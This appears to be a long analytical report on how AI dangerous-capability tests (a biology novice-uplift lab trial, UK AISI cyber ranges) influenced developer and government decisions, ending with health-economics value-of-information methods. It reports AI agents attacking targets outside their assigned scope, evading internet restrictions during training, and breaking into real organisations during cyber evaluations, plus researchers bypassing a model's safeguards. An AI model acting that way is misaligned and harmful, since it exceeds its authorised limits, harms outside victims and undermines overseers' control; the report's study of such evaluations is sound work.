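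A statement like that warns of a risk, but it could also attract biotechnology customers. Laboratory troubleshooting is useful for making vaccines as well as for misuse, so a developer could have commercial reasons to aim for a high score. There is no clear evidence that any developer trained for the VCT, but a funder can't assume that a test has no steering effect just because it measures a dangerous capability.

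### A trial in a real laboratory

A model can answer questions better than a virologist without enabling a beginner to do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to models helps beginners in the laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off.

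The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus they tried to produce was harmless. The staff who assessed their work did not know which group each participant was in. The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

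Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (a preliminary exercise) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

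Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.76). In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each task's steps, even when they did not finish.

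The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result, four successes with AI and five without, is about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely would therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 29%. The evidence against a tripling is stronger, since the result is about six times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it triples the odds.

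AI helped novices much more in work done at a computer than in the laboratory trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and on some tasks better than experts. Physical skill may explain the difference, since both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial's participants may also have used the models badly, since four in ten of those with AI never uploaded an image. The models also often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning.

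The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. The METR post compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. It argues that models overtake experts on most benchmarks within months, so the yearly costs are closer than the totals. The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. The forum said in *Latest from the FMF* that the study would help with building appropriate safeguards into models. The AI companies that back the forum therefore had an interest in the result, but Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, and funders had no authority over the design.

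### Why the trial relaxed no safeguard

The result changed forecasts. Before it was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists overestimated the most.

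The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Sixty-five of them answered again after seeing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A forecaster who made that same change would have gained about 0.9% of the maximum on the measure used for cruxes, less than half of what the best near-term questions in the adversarial collaboration were expected to provide.

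A change of that size is unlikely to reverse a decision about safeguards. If the damage were exactly $1 trillion, the expected loss would fall from $3 billion to $2 billion. A safeguard that prevented 5% of that loss (an invented figure) would be worth $150 million before the trial and $100 million after. The trial would therefore reverse the decision only if the safeguard cost between those amounts. Anthropic has described the extra computing cost of its classifiers as moderate.

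No developer or government appears to have relaxed a safeguard because of the trial. Anthropic had the clearest opportunity to do so, because the trial included Opus 4 and Anthropic had said that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In the pooled analysis of the three core tasks, the estimated benefit of AI was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The whole interval is below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had considered acceptable in its own trial.

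The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one trial graded written plans and the other counted successful experiments. Hong and colleagues also warned against using their figure as an estimate of the worst case, partly because people may learn to use AI better. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

A more basic problem was that the tested models were old by the time the results came out. Four new leading models were released while the trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published six months after the last session. Suppose a null result lowers the probability that an old model is dangerous from 0.30 to 0.10, and that safeguards are worth having when the probability of danger is above 0.25. The developer would then drop the safeguards for the old model. Suppose also that the successor is certain to be dangerous if the old model is, and has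 a 40% chance of being dangerous if the old model is harmless. The null result lowers the probability that the successor is dangerous only from 0.58 to 0.46, which is still above 0.25, so the developer keeps the successor's safeguards.

A positive result would remain useful for longer than a negative one. If novices with last year's models had succeeded far more often than novices without them, newer models would probably help at least as much. A slow trial is therefore better for confirming a danger than for ruling one out. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a hypothetical repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. But the forecasters expected only 7% to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat, so they thought such a result unlikely. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

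The METR post recommends running these trials about twice a year and using them to check whether quick benchmarks are good guides to laboratory work. It argues that a delay of a few months is tolerable if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release. This argument fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. A trial finished before such a release could have much more decision value than one on a model that the developer still controls.

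### What a result is worth under Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic replaced its policy six days after the date on the trial's preprint. Anthropic (2026) said when announcing the new version that its biological tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It had supported the laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found those results ambiguous too, especially since more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

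Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the company's earlier pledge not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The company reasoned that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not.

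The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is similar to the old ASL-3 threshold and concerns helping people with basic training make known kinds of weapons. CB-2 concerns helping more capable groups, such as teams with expert support, make novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

*CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, records that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

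In its new policy, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known weapons. This rules out removing them after a reassuring test result, an option Anthropic had left open in 2025. Another test of whether its leading models have crossed CB-1 therefore has almost no value for deciding whether to keep the protections. The result could still affect how much the classifiers block and which scientists get exemptions.

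A test result on the CB-2 threshold could change more of what Anthropic does. If a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to give policymakers recommendations about the most worrying threats. Anthropic no longer promises to hold the model back until the company can stop well-resourced attackers.

Losing that promise can greatly reduce a test's value of information. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of revealing a danger for which no adequate safeguard exists, and that holding the model back would then be worth 100. The test is worth 8 if the developer has an 80% chance of holding the model back, but only 2 if that chance falls to 20%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how likely Anthropic was to keep its old promise under commercial pressure. If it would never have paused, the test was already worth less than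 8 before the rewrite, which only made this visible.

Some of the tests' value could shift to officials and other developers. They may learn more than before because the new policy requires a public report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. But Anthropic said that uncertainty about its results had made it harder to persuade others to act, and that governments had moved slowly.

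### Whether developers would have acted anyway

One objection to crediting these tests with the safeguards is that developers would have added them anyway. The timing supports this objection, because Anthropic chose stronger protection for its next leading model before it had that model's test results, and OpenAI changed its classification when the scores had barely changed.

But the policies and the earlier tests may have led the developers to prepare. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers to meet its ASL-3 standard. It would probably have built some protection against biological misuse anyway, if only to protect its reputation. The policy gave it a reason to have that protection ready by a particular release, and tests of earlier models suggested which release that would be. So any single test probably made little difference to the safeguards, though the tests and the policy together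 made more.

Critics also suspect that developers interpret results to suit themselves, and developers do have wide discretion. Anthropic treated a result of 2.53 as too close to a threshold of 2.8, and it judged that a model which could significantly help well-resourced attackers had not crossed CB-2. That judgement is consistent with the definition of CB-2, which also requires the potential for damage far beyond past catastrophes. But outsiders cannot fully check it, because Anthropic keeps some thresholds and results secret for safety reasons.

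In the best-documented cases of 2025, developers used their discretion to be more cautious than the scores required. Anthropic added safeguards after a result within its acceptable limit, and OpenAI added them without definitive evidence. Both accepted some extra computing costs and wrongly blocked questions from legitimate users. These cases are evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion, that developers always treat unclear results as permission to do less.

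The ASL-3 case is weaker evidence about how biological tests affect expensive decisions, because Anthropic described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. Anthropic also warned that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, and it changed its policy before any model forced it to choose between those safeguards and a pause. No biological test is known to have made a leading developer abandon a release or delay one for long.

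The METR post advises developers to build safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them, and to think about which results should trigger their use. Before paying for another trial, a funder could ask a developer to state in writing which success rates would lead it to tighten its safeguards, relax them or hold back a model, and for how many months it would accept the result as evidence about newer models. If the developer would do the same at every success rate, the funder would learn this before spending another $1.9 million.

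## Cyber tests and the decisions of developers and governments in 2026

Results from the laboratory trial of biological uplift became public six months after its last session, but cyber test results reached decision-makers much faster. On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, British ministers cited a government test of the model in a letter to business leaders. Later that year, developers restricted some models and withheld another, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two more, and AI agents broke into real organisations. Some of these decisions followed tests, some followed incidents, and several followed both.

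A decision that follows a test may have happened anyway. Let p be the probability of the decision given the test result, and q its probability if nobody had run the test. If the test can only make the decision more likely, then

share of such decisions due to the test = 1 − q ÷ p

In an invented example, ministers have a 90% chance of writing to businesses after a government test, and a 60% chance if they have only the developer's announcement. The test then accounts for a third of the letters sent after a test.

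Nobody can observe q, but some evidence bears on it. If the decision came before the test, the test can't have influenced it. Officials who cite a result have seen it, but they may be citing it to support something they already meant to do. A threshold published in advance is better evidence, because it commits someone to different actions at different scores.

### What the British tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Its hardest tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network and divides a complete attack into 32 steps. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. Counting steps gives the kind of partial credit that Open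 Philanthropy asked for in 2023. It allowed AISI to see that Claude Opus 4.6 could get halfway through the attack before any model had completed it.

The table adds later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in December.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
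|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Not finished | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 6 of 10 | Finished 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Never finished |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | Every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | Every completed run |

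The rise from 3 to 6 out of 10 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.37). The newer Mythos was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial systems, and this is better evidence that it was stronger.

AISI also measures task horizons on shorter hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or growth of 5.9 times a year. AISI then reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, though it could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun. The test was almost too easy to measure further progress, because only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could still calculate horizons only because it limited the text a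 model could process on each task to a fortieth of what it allowed on the ranges.

The two ranges in use that spring had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Such a range is better for ruling out a danger than for ruling one in, to use the terms of Coefficient Giving's 2025 call.

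AISI intended Zero Energy as a test that could rule one in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with an American security company, gave it much stronger protections and planted no route for an attacker to find. Designing and building it took five months, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive had expected the series of tests to last much longer.

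The pass rate doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The result is more worrying than April's, although AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders took part, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

### How developers restricted their models

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through a programme for securing important software called Project Glasswing. The model's discovery of software flaws got more attention than any benchmark score. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the discovery as thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Construct validity is hardly an issue when a model finds flaws in software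 that people use. The partners could also act on the finding by fixing the flaws before others found them.

AISI published its results after Anthropic had announced the restriction, so the publication can't have caused it. But AISI had tested the model before release, and Anthropic may have known the results. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did, and it was publicly available by June. The two companies made different decisions about access despite similar results on this range, so the score alone can't explain either decision. Epoch AI notes that sceptics used GPT-5.5's similar scores, and the absence of a catastrophe after its launch, to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated.

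A more useful measurement for such a decision may be how soon others will catch up. AISI found that a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, trailed the best models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the newer gap applied to Mythos Preview, restricting it in April gave defenders until between August and November. A developer that knows this can compare the benefit of those months with the sales it gives up.

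OpenAI tied its restrictions to thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version, a model has "High" cyber capability if it could remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It is "Critical" if, for example, it could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated that model as High in February, as a precaution. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it classed Astra as Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber features. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

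Because OpenAI had published the levels in advance, it is fairly easy to attribute the restricted access to the "Critical" classification, but harder to attribute that classification to a test. The February decision was precautionary, so it doesn't show that any score had crossed a threshold. By September, OpenAI had also seen what its agents could do to a real company, which was evidence that no simulated network could provide.

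AISI later published a result about what Astra tends to do, as well as what it can do. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. AISI published the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, and OpenAI did not withdraw the model.

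On the same day, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a case in which a test did stop a release. Reuters' summary, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), says that OpenAI dropped the planned October public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a private test of alignment (whether a model does what its operators intend), not of hacking skill. The people who ran it worked for the people who decided, so the result was almost certain to be used. OpenAI could also tolerate the delay. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by the middle of November, so the test seems to have set OpenAI back by weeks rather than a whole generation of models.

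Even here an incident may have helped. Eight days before the report, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round restrictions on its internet access, and the company paused much of its work on its most capable models. An incident like that can lead a test result to change a decision it would not otherwise have changed. Suppose a company releases a model unless it thinks the probability of serious misbehaviour is above 0.5. If its initial estimate is 0.10, a positive result from the 80% test in the hazard example raises the estimate to 0.31, and the company releases the model. If an incident has already raised the estimate to 0.30, the same result raises it to 0.63, and the company holds the model back. Neither the test nor the incident would have stopped the release alone, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

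### Letters from ministers and regulators

The April letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), is the clearest case of a government citing a test as grounds for action. In it, the technology secretary and security minister wrote that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had previously assessed. They asked every business to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

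The ministers also wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. AISI's February estimate, which it published after the letter, was 4.7 months. The ministers may have rounded it, or AISI may have given them a newer figure. They told businesses that the right precautions were the same as for conventional attacks, and would presumably have given that advice at any of these rates. But the test could change how urgently they gave it and whether anyone listened.

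Ministers might have written even without AISI's tests, since Anthropic's announcement was alarming and OpenAI had expanded its restricted cyber programme the night before. But an official who relied only on Anthropic would have been repeating a company's claims about its own product. The law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out that AISI had run the same tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

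Six days later the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), cited AISI's evaluation and the ministers' letter, and told operators to assess and reduce the risk from frontier models, in line with their existing security duties. Ofcom said it would contact them to check their progress. AISI's result had more force with these operators because they already had legal obligations, whereas a business could ignore the ministers.

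Black described Mythos as "incrementally" more capable than earlier models, while the ministers had written "substantially". Both were summarising the same evaluation and concluded that companies should act.

Financial regulators relied less on tests. In May, the FCA, which supervises financial firms' conduct in Britain, said in a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do. They named no test to support this, and said the statement was not meant to introduce new expectations. In Australia, the banking regulator APRA warned on 30 April that models such as Mythos would make attacks more likely, faster and larger. The warning accompanied findings from a review APRA had carried out in late 2025, so at least part of that work began before anyone had tested Mythos. A week later, ASIC, which regulates Australian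 companies and markets, urged firms to strengthen their defences.

None of this produced a British law on frontier AI. A bill to protect critical services was already going through Parliament when the ministers wrote. Five months after AISI's first Mythos results, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

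The EU's main change to its AI rules that summer can't have been a response to these tests either. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it postponed duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, before the cyber results of the following spring, and those results did not stop it from becoming law.

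Zero Energy prompted more warnings in December. The NCSC said that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take old systems offline if they could not maintain them. He said that only the urgency of this advice was new. He also cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

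The day before AISI published its findings, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI, and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027. TRT Haber reports that he had already seen the findings, so they may have influenced his speech. But a week earlier, an AI-assisted attack had hit the department that pays state benefits, and millions of claimants were still locked out of many of its online systems. The Jakarta Post mentions other recent attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission. Any prime minister would have had reason to speak about AI that week, so q was probably high.

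### Washington's order and the Fable 5 shutdown

US officials changed course within a month of the Mythos announcement. On 5 May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared a possible new system to drug approval. But the White House raised the idea and backed away from it within 48 hours, according to Bailey's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready* (2026).

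On 2 June, President Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had specified 90 days, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. Tom's Hardware said that Mythos and other powerful models had clearly prompted the order. The timing fits, but the only reason quoted in DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026) is that advanced cyber capabilities raise new national security considerations. Crediting AISI or CAISI would require evidence that officials had used their results, which the published reason doesn't provide.

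The order did create a decision for future tests to inform. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a classified cyber benchmark determines which systems count as "covered frontier models", and the request for early access applies to those. Setting this threshold in advance ought to make it easier to establish whether a test result led to a decision. But the White House has kept the framework secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the reviews or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and found the process productive.

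De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argued that officials could publish the threshold and keep the tests secret, as export rules have long done for encryption. An opinion piece in Semafor, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, replied in effect that the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on cyberattack and defence, which officials would want to keep private anyway. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing whether any score has delayed or changed a release.

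*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed the framework weeks after rogue agents breached companies. The June order had already called for the framework, which was due at the start of August, so the timing alone does not show that the breaches prompted it.

The government's most forceful action had a different kind of trigger. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the ban the first known use of export controls of this kind.

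According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In Anthropic's own checks, several older and weaker models could identify the same flaws. If so, the report was poor evidence that Fable 5 added to the danger, because it did not compare Fable 5's abilities with what people could already do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government never published its reasoning.

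According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours before the launch looking for ways round the safeguards, and found none that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. The government still issued the order, and one specific example of failure influenced that decision more than many mostly reassuring results.

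Testing played a part in the reversal. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks, and two weeks of joint work to analyse and approve Fable 5. CAISI's tests were probably part of that work and gave officials a defensible reason to lift the controls, but Lutnick did not say what would have happened if the new classifier had done badly.

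### What the incidents changed

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach.

These decisions are easier to attribute than most of those that followed tests. Hawley could not have investigated a breach that had not happened, so q was zero for his inquiry. OpenAI had little other reason to stop profitable work that summer. The list excludes the investigation of AI companies that the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September, because it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

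In July, agents with internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of AISI's 122 runs of a hacking challenge, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in response and resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, after it had tightened internet access and begun to monitor runs in real time (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations for a time. Because of the incidents, fewer measurements were available while OpenAI was preparing and releasing Astra.

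These events were both measurements and incidents, because the agents escaped during tests. A funder has to subtract the expected damage from such escapes from a test's value. The 80% test in the hazard example was worth 7.6. An 8% chance of doing 100 of damage to outsiders is an expected loss of 8, which would cancel all of that value.

Earlier measurements may have affected how people interpreted the breach. By July, AISI had reported that models could take over weakly defended networks, and OpenAI had treated its models as High in cyber since February. Someone who knew this had less reason to dismiss the breach as a fluke. OpenAI might also have been slower to consider the "Critical" level if it had not already written it down. But the training pause can be explained without either, since a company whose agents have attacked another company has enough reason to pause training.

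Incidents probably prompt stronger action than tests because they have a victim and nobody can say the conditions were artificial. Every range result in 2026 came with a list of ways the simulation was easier than reality. But tests are worth funding partly because they can come before any damage is done. The range results were public three months before the breach, yet they did not lead OpenAI or AISI to contain its agents well enough.

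### Do results move officials, or wear them out?

By early 2025, some people who worked on AI safety had given up on using evaluations to persuade policymakers. They argued that AI was too unfamiliar, and legal precedents too few, for a scientific finding to be enough without a recommendation and some means of enforcement. Others replied that evaluations were also for experts who needed to know the current state of AI.

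Test results appear to have had some influence on policymakers in 2026, contrary to the strong form of this view. Ministers and Ofcom cited AISI's work within two weeks of the Mythos announcement. But officials mostly gave advice or asked for cooperation. When they went further, they used existing powers, such as Ofcom's oversight of essential services and the Commerce Department's export controls. No new binding law on frontier models in Britain or the US can be traced to a cyber test. A funder who wants a test to influence a government should therefore find out which official could act on it under existing law, because a result is unlikely to lead to new powers in time.

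When OpenAI's o1 was one of the newest models, the policy writer Anton Leicht observed in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers kept releasing models alongside alarming test results that did not affect the release. Each time no harm followed, he argued, opponents of regulation had another reason to ignore the next result. He also thought alarming findings suited developers, because hacking ability shows that a model is capable. He expected the findings to look more like publicity as more of them appeared in companies' launch material.

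Claims about the models' cyber abilities raised suspicions of marketing. The Record reported that the security technologist Bruce Schneier and others had cautioned against overstating the immediate threat from Mythos, because earlier tools had prompted similar warnings. OpenAI claimed state-of-the-art cybersecurity performance for Astra in the same week that it classed the model as Critical. AISI, a government body that sells no models, confirmed part of what Anthropic had claimed, which weakens the suspicion. But AISI depends on companies for access before launch, and companies can also use its findings as advertising.

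Officials have not obviously tired of alarming results. The NCSC used more urgent language in December, after eight months of such results, than ministers had in April. This is a weak test of Leicht's claim, because the results had become more alarming and real attacks were happening at the same time. A better test would be whether a result no worse than April's would still prompt a letter from ministers. The sceptics came closer to what Leicht predicted when they treated the lack of a disaster after GPT-5.5's launch as a reason to discount warnings about another model.

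His complaint about releases is partly out of date. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber features and never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. But GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale when AISI announced that a version without safeguards had broken into AISI's hardest range in every completed run. OpenAI replied that the version on sale had stricter safeguards and that users needed extra vetting for wider cyber access. That reply is reasonable if the safeguards work, but Zero Energy was not designed to test whether they do.

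Leicht wanted evaluators, or somebody else, to attach a recommendation to each result and to say whether it concerned the model tested or the direction of progress. Britain came close to this in December, when AISI published the measurement and the NCSC told organisations what to do about it. Neither said whether OpenAI should have released the model. To check whether organisations followed the advice, the government could compare how many obtained Cyber Essentials certificates or joined the NCSC's warning service in the months before and after each announcement.

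## How funders of health and poverty research put a number on information

Open Philanthropy made a qualitative case for its AI benchmarks, but it has quantified the benefits of medical research. Good Ventures' *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* values the benefit of a tuberculosis trial at $54 billion, counting one extra year in which 539,500 years of healthy life are saved, at $100,000 each. The trial cost $320,000, not counting later trials and the roll-out. Some health-research bodies and the charity evaluator GiveWell go further and estimate how likely a study is to change a decision and how much that change would be worth.

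### From one patient to a health service

Health economists start with a model that turns inputs, such as a drug's price and its effect on survival, into a net benefit per patient. The net benefit is the health gained, converted to money at a fixed rate, minus the cost. They usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health.

Because the inputs are uncertain, a computer draws thousands of plausible sets of them and calculates each treatment's net benefit for each set. The expected value of perfect information is the average gain from choosing the best treatment for each set instead of always choosing the one that is best on average. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes this from the value of learning one input exactly and from the value of collecting particular data, such as the results of a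 trial of a given size.

In an invented example, a new treatment looks better than the old one by $2,000 per patient, with a standard deviation of $10,000, so there is a 42% chance that it is worse. Uncertainty about its effect on survival accounts for 80% of the variance. A trial of 200 patients would measure that effect with a standard error as large as the current uncertainty about it.

| What doctors learn | Value per patient |
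|---|---|
| Every input exactly | $3,070 |
| The effect on survival exactly | $2,660 |
| The result of an 800-patient trial | $2,290 |
| The result of a 200-patient trial | $1,650 |

Quadrupling the size of the trial raises its value by only 39%. To get the total value, economists multiply the value per patient, v, by the number of patients who will face the decision:

total value = v × sum over years t of [ Nₜ × uₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ ]

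Here N is the number of new patients in a year, u is the uptake (the share of patients whose doctors follow the result) and r is the discount rate. With 4,000 new patients a year, a 3% discount rate and a trial that takes the first three of ten years, the 800-patient trial is worth about $52 million. With only 50% uptake, it is worth $26 million.

The number of years to count is a judgement. A Dutch study of rectal cancer surgery, *Image-guided navigation for locally advanced primary and locally recurrent rectal cancer*, counted 1,634 patients a year for ten years. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money*, a study of HIV treatment in Africa, assumed the treatment would last 50 years. At the Dutch study's 4% discount rate, the same information is worth more than two and a half times as much over 50 years as over ten.

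### Two trials of the method

The programme that commissions research for Britain's National Health Service tried these calculations in 2002 and 2003. *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) analysed four topics, including screening for an eye disease and antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. Each topic took about six weeks of full-time work, spread over 10 to 12 weeks. According to *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018), the panels received the results in time and found them interesting, but the results did not affect any decisions.

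Carlson and colleagues ran a pilot at SWOG, an American network that runs cancer trials. A committee at SWOG scores proposals from 1 (best) to 5 and decides which go to the National Cancer Institute for funding. In 2015 and 2016, the committee scored nine proposals before and after seeing an estimate of each one's value.

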